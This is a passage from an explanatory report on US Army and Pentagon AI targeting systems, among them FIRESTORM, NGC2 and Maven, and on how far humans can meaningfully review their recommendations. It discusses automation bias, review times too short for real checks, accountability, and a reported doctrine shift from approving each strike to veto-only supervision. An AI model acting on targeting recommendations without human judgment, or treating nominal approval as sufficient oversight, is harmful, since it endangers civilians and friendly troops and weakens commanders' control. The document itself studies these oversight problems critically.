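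In Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024), Miller gave part of the credit for the faster targeting to simpler procedures, which don't require AI. The Army had stopped over-classifying information, so soldiers could send it to allies without a person in between. It had also replaced PowerPoint slides with a shared task board.

Ross Coffman, by then a lieutenant general and deputy commander of Army Futures Command, said at the same event that the shared picture let the Army pick "the one shooter" and avoid wasting missiles. The same benefits had been claimed for FIRESTORM in 2020, but the Defense One article doesn't name the software that chose the shooter.

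The public record of FIRESTORM ends in 2022. In 2021 it was not a program of record, meaning it had no formal place in the military's acquisition system. No source found reports that it later became one, was cancelled, or was merged with another system. Research prototypes often end without an announcement, and engineers may have reused parts of the code under another name. The 2020 demonstration used a stand-in for the TITAN ground station. In March 2024, Palantir received a $178 million contract to deliver ten TITAN prototypes.

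### Next Generation Command and Control

On October 2, 2025, the Army closed Army Futures Command, the parent organization of both Quarterback and Project Convergence. It merged the command with its training command to form the Transformation and Training Command. Project Convergence continued, and by 2026 its main purpose was to test a system called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2).

NGC2 is an attempt to replace the Army's separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with one set of shared data. Its four layers are transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and other computing equipment), data, and applications. The data layer does roughly what Rainmaker was supposed to do, and weapon-pairing software would belong in the applications layer.

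Two divisions tried competing versions. Anduril, a defense technology company, led the team working with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, and Lockheed Martin led the team working with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. In June 2026 the U.S. Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer for both, with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, as partners.

The 4th Infantry Division had already moved its artillery to a new program, the Artillery Execution Suite, in September 2025. According to Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the division also trained AI models to go through sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviews each nomination and decides whether to order fire. The models' task is closer to the first of McEnery's four jobs for Quarterback, identifying the threat, than to the last, recommending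 which weapon to use.

The largest trial of NGC2 so far was Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from July 20 to 29, 2026. It involved about 10,000 participants, 90 technologies and a dedicated opposing force, making it far more demanding than the 2020 demonstrations, which used a handful of sensors and weapons. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "functional but not optimized" (Terrill, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, 2026). The Army declared it ready to expand to more units, though DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reported that some parts might not move forward.

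The problems at Fort Irwin were basic. Computers performed so poorly in the heat that soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in ice water, and the soldiers' new drones were not connected to NGC2 at the time, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. A drone outside the network can still help the soldier flying it, but software elsewhere can't use the data it collects.

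The Army's research laboratory brought COA-GPT, an experimental planning program, to the same event. The program uses generative AI to draft and compare courses of action. The laboratory aims to cut planning from "days or hours to seconds", according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Seven years earlier, McEnery had hoped for a similar reduction, from 96 hours to 96 seconds. The Army's article reports no measured time.

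Armored units are getting NGC2 in stages. III Armored Corps in Texas, whose feedback Ketula Patel had once wanted for FIRESTORM, began receiving new equipment in September 2026, but only for the transport and infrastructure layers (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The data and application layers, where a tool like Quarterback would run, are to follow. I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific, is due to be the first to get all four layers. Anduril's contract to expand the system is worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, including $162.8 million for the base period. In October, nine companies won a total of $93.6 million to write applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The general in charge of fielding NGC2 said that month that how fast the rest of the Army gets it depends on money.

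### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, had the most users of any targeting software in 2026 and did not come out of Project Convergence. It combines data and intelligence from many sources to help commanders identify and strike targets faster. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

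Maven serves the whole military, but a Pentagon memo of March 9, 2026 gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The memo also ordered the services to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it secure funding that FIRESTORM is not known to have. No source found confirms that the Pentagon met the deadline.

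No source found says that Maven or NGC2 developed from Quarterback or FIRESTORM. Palantir worked on a Rainmaker prototype, TITAN, NGC2 and Maven, so it may have carried some ideas, and perhaps some code, from one to another. At most, that would connect Maven to Rainmaker, not to the advice for tank crews that McEnery and Wisham had in mind.

Maven has a wartime record, unlike the Army's experimental software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He did not say how many of those targets Maven had found, how many would have been found without it, or how many were correctly identified.

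## Human judgment in AI-assisted targeting

People at Yuma had to approve what FIRESTORM proposed before any weapon fired. The Army defends such software largely by pointing to this step. The value of that approval depends on what the person could see and how long they had to look.

### Who decided what at Yuma

An engagement involves four decisions: whether the object is an enemy, whether to attack it, with which weapon, and whether to fire now. Coffman told Breaking Defense that a person had to confirm that detected forces were an enemy or a threat before any engagement, by direct or indirect fire. His account, together with C4ISRNET's description of the long cannon shot, gives roughly this division of work:

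| Decision | What software did first | Person's part in direct fire | Person's part in indirect fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an enemy? | Labeled the object | Someone confirmed it, and the gunner looked through the sights | Someone confirmed it |
| Should the Army attack it? | Ranked it against other targets | The gunner could decline to fire | An operator approved the target |
| With which weapon? | Recommended one | No separate choice described | An operator approved the recommendation |
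| Fire now? | Turned the gun toward it, on some vehicles | The gunner pulled the trigger | An operator approved, and a crew that could not see the target fired |

The gunner's look through the sights is a real second check because it adds new evidence. If the software has mistaken a farm truck for an armored vehicle, the gunner may notice. An artillery crew can't make this check, so catching the error depends on the person who approved the target, who may be looking at the same sensor data that caused it. In the cannon shot, the last three decisions seem to have been made at once, with a few clicks.

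The software acted before people did on all four decisions. It also automatically added the positions of friendly and hostile forces to everyone's digital maps, so a hostile symbol could presumably appear on a crew's screen before anyone had confirmed it. Coffman's rule required confirmation before firing, not before the symbol appeared. People could review only what the software put forward, so they had nothing to approve if it missed a dangerous target or ranked it near the bottom of the list.

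### The Army's case

Coffman argued mainly that the system would help soldiers survive. With data from distant sensors, they could locate an enemy long before they could see it, and avoid it or prepare an ambush. In a tank battle, the crew that fires first has a large advantage, so passing a message a minute sooner can save a crew's lives.

A shared map also helps troops avoid firing on their own side, according to Breaking Defense. Without one, soldiers have to piece the battle together from several systems that each show part of it. But the map has to be current. If a friendly vehicle's radio fails, the vehicle may stay on the map at its old position or vanish from it, and a gunner who has learned to trust the map may then mistake the vehicle for an enemy. No source found gives figures on friendly fire with and without FIRESTORM.

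Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his analysts often left intelligence unused because there were too few of them to go through it. He favors using AI in selecting targets for this reason. A slower process run entirely by people is not necessarily more careful, because intelligence that nobody reads can't protect civilians or friendly troops.

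In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a critic of autonomous weapons, recalls leading a Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was close. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos still thinks that AI able to combine sensor feeds and flag contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that it should inform such decisions and never make them.

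Ramos argues that close combat requires judging people's intentions from context, which he thinks computers can't do. A child crouching by a road may be playing or planting a bomb. This is a better argument against autonomous weapons in a crowded street than against software that picks a howitzer to strike an air defense launcher in the desert. His own story also partly weakens his argument, because an experienced officer used his judgment that day and got it wrong.

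Ramos and the other critics cited below write about autonomous weapons or AI targeting in general, not about Quarterback or FIRESTORM. Their objections apply to those two only to the extent that their designs resembled the systems being criticized.

### Time to check a recommendation

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The simplest concern is that people won't have time to check those decisions.

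An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation can review 180 an hour without breaks. Twenty seconds is enough time to read a label, look at an image and glance at a map, but not to ask another unit whether it has people in the area or to find out how old the image is.

A large number of targets is an easier problem than a short time to decide on each one, because an army can add reviewers. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is one every 86 seconds. For one person to spend ten minutes on each target, seven reviewers would have to be on duty around the clock, which is a small staff for a war. The staff would have to be larger if it also had to reject many bad recommendations. Planners can also check fixed targets long before a war starts.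 Extra reviewers are much less help to a tank crew facing a target that will shoot back in ten seconds.

A fast data link also doesn't have to shorten the review. In a hypothetical 20-minute process, relaying data takes 17 minutes and checking it takes three. If software cuts the relaying to 20 seconds and the officer still takes three minutes to check, the whole process takes three minutes and 20 seconds, one-sixth of the original time. The Army could spend some of the saved time on a longer check.

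Human review is at risk when the Army sets a time goal for the whole targeting process. The 20 seconds that C4ISRNET reported at Yuma included the order to engage, so any human approval had to happen within that time, as did the transmission of satellite data through Washington State. This was tolerable on a closed range where the operators knew the scenario. If commanders treat 20 seconds as the standard in a war, tired operators could cut their review short, since it is the one step they can always shorten.

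### Trusting the machine too much

Wisham told Defense One that soldiers "will grow trust very, very rapidly" through experience with a tool that generally works and helps them. He said building trust in big decision aids "will be much harder."

He didn't explain the difference in detail, but one likely cause is that bad advice can go unnoticed for much longer than faulty equipment. A soldier with a faulty night sight finds out the same evening. But a commander who follows a recommendation to use the cannon, and sees it destroy the target, still doesn't know whether a mortar would have been enough and left the cannon free for a more serious threat. So soldiers may be slow to trust a decision aid, as Wisham feared, or they may trust it for poor reasons, such as never having noticed it fail.

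The second possibility has some experimental support. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw ambiguous images and decided whether each target was an enemy combatant or a civilian. A robot or virtual agent then gave its opinion, and the participants could change their answers. The agent's disagreements were random, so they carried no information. In both experiments, participants still changed their answers in more than half of the cases where the agent disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

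A hypothetical example shows how much deferring to bad advice can reduce accuracy. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, and an adviser disagrees with them at random half the time. If the person gives way in 60% of the disagreements, they are right in only 44% of those cases and 62% of cases overall, compared with 80% without the adviser.

The participants were not soldiers, and real targeting software is much better than random. If an adviser is usually right, deferring to it is often sensible. Critics of automation often suggest that operators should commit to their own judgment before they see the computer's, but these participants had done that and still deferred.

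Other people err in the opposite direction. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, some of whom had advice from an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI. The participants again came from the general public, so the result may not predict how Army operators will behave, but it gives the Army a reason to test them.

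The Army could test human review fairly cheaply by slipping known errors into training exercises, such as a friendly vehicle labeled as hostile, and counting how many the operators catch at different speeds. None of the published accounts of FIRESTORM mentions a test like this. Without one, nobody can say how many mistakes the Army prevents by having a human approve every shot.

### Opaque reasoning and bad data

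Even programmers can't easily explain how their neural networks, the kind of software behind most image recognition, produce their results. When Defense One raised this about the Army's plans in 2019, Wisham replied that people aren't as explainable as we like to think. Anthony Stenz, then a director of software engineering at Uber's self-driving group, said people trust something "because it works, not because you understand it", and that the way to show it works is to run many tests. Dieter Fox of the chipmaker NVIDIA said researchers were developing ways to inspect networks to see why they produced a result.

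Stenz's reply is the most useful of the three, but it depends on more evidence than the Army has made public. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent trials in a row without an error. The September 2020 demonstrations involved a handful of targets. Some of the old trials also become irrelevant when an enemy changes its camouflage, a problem that testers of self-driving cars don't usually face.

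For FIRESTORM, opacity was probably a smaller problem in choosing the weapon than in identifying the target. An engineer can trace each branch of a decision tree like FIRESTORM's. The computer Wisham imagined would also have given the tank commander the reasons for its choice. These reasons help a commander who has information the software lacks, such as that the wingman is low on ammunition. But if a bus has been misidentified as a tank, the reasons for choosing the weapon will still sound sensible, so they won't help the commander catch the mistake.

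Such mistakes pass down the whole chain, and agreement between sources can hide them. If three independent sources each have a 1 in 10 chance of mistaking a bus for a tank, the chance that all three do is 1 in 1,000. If all three take the label from the same database, the chance is still 1 in 10, but the operator sees three sources in agreement. In Ramos's firefight, several sources agreed on the wrong target.

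Early in the Iran war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. ABC17 News reported that the Pentagon was investigating and that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part, so the case is weak evidence against AI. It does show that an approver would need the date of the information and a fresh look at the site to catch such an error. Software could supply both, or withhold strike recommendations based on old records. At Yuma, operators sometimes sent a drone to check an identification, which is the right kind of remedy, though it takes time.

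### Skill and responsibility

Officers who only approve matches may forget how to make them. They would need that skill most when jamming cuts the network, which is also when the software is least useful. The obvious remedy is to train regularly without the software, as pilots practice flying by hand. Coffman's team had reason to plan for this, given how often the network failed in 2020. No source found for this report measures whether people who use targeting software lose skill, so this objection rests on analogy.

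Responsibility is a harder question. After the shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. With a system like Quarterback, the people who labeled the training images, set the values of different targets, and estimated the kill probabilities would all have shaped the decision before it reached the officer. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that an AI tool's operator and the operator's commanders must answer for using it lawfully, and that none of the responsibility lies in the software.

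That lets investigators know whom to ask, but it doesn't give the operator the means to do the job. An officer with 20 seconds and no way to check the sensor data is blamed for errors that nobody in that position could have caught, which does little to prevent the next one. One advantage of software over a radio conversation is that it can record what it recommended, what data it used, who approved it and how long they looked. With those records, investigators could determine whether the officer was careless or had no realistic chance of catching the error, provided that the military keeps the records and lets someone outside the unit read them.

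### What Pentagon policy covers

CNN reported that commanders are responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but that existing law sets no explicit limits on where a military may use AI in the targeting process. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a policy whose current version dates from 2023.

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous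 weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks.

A decision support system is neither kind of weapon, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore probably did not cover FIRESTORM when it recommended a cannon to an operator in the 2020 demonstrations. When FIRESTORM turned a gun toward a target, the software and the gun together look more like a semi-autonomous weapon, which would have to meet the directive's standards for testing and for controls that operators can understand, but would not need the senior review. Yet the recommendation for the cannon needed more scrutiny, because in that case nobody looked through a gunsight before firing.

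Just Security describes the same gap in the Iran war, where AI has been advising on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. It also gives an example of a problem that any fast targeting system would face. A commander approves a drone attack on a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank that the drones then find.

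The Pentagon's AI principles apply more broadly than the directive's definitions because they cover the department's AI capabilities in general. The Secretary of Defense adopted them in February 2020, seven months before the Yuma demonstrations. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods. Reliable means that the military tests each system for a defined use throughout its life. By that standard, Patel's 2021 remark that her team had no quantified data showed that FIRESTORM was still an unfinished prototype.

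For weapons, the central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon has not specified what level is appropriate. The US told the United Nations in 2016 that it depends on the situation, according to Just Security. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version of the directive did not require a human in the loop. The policy section of the 2023 version doesn't either. Officials nonetheless often describe the policy as keeping a human in the loop, and one told NOTUS that the directive had always done so. Coffman's promise that a person would confirm every target was therefore stricter than the directive, and the Army could have dropped it without violating the requirement for human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023)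 called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons.

Allies use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for appropriate levels of judgment and care.

The directive may have changed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No report was found that the Pentagon has issued the update.

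A separate change could matter more for systems like FIRESTORM. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, relying on a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April and has not released. Commanders would supervise recommendations and hold a veto instead of approving each engagement in advance. This account is second-hand, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", so it needs caution. If it is accurate, strikes would go ahead by default when an officer falls behind on reviewing them, rather than wait for approval.

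The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported. That would cover decision support as well as weapons, but the bill uses the Pentagon's phrase without defining it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Sen. Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in charge of lethal force. Michael Horowitz, who led the last update of the Pentagon's directive and co-wrote the nine-country experiment, told NOTUS he was not especially worried about a new version of the directive. He thought Congress could do more good by passing a law that keeps people at the center of decisions to use force.
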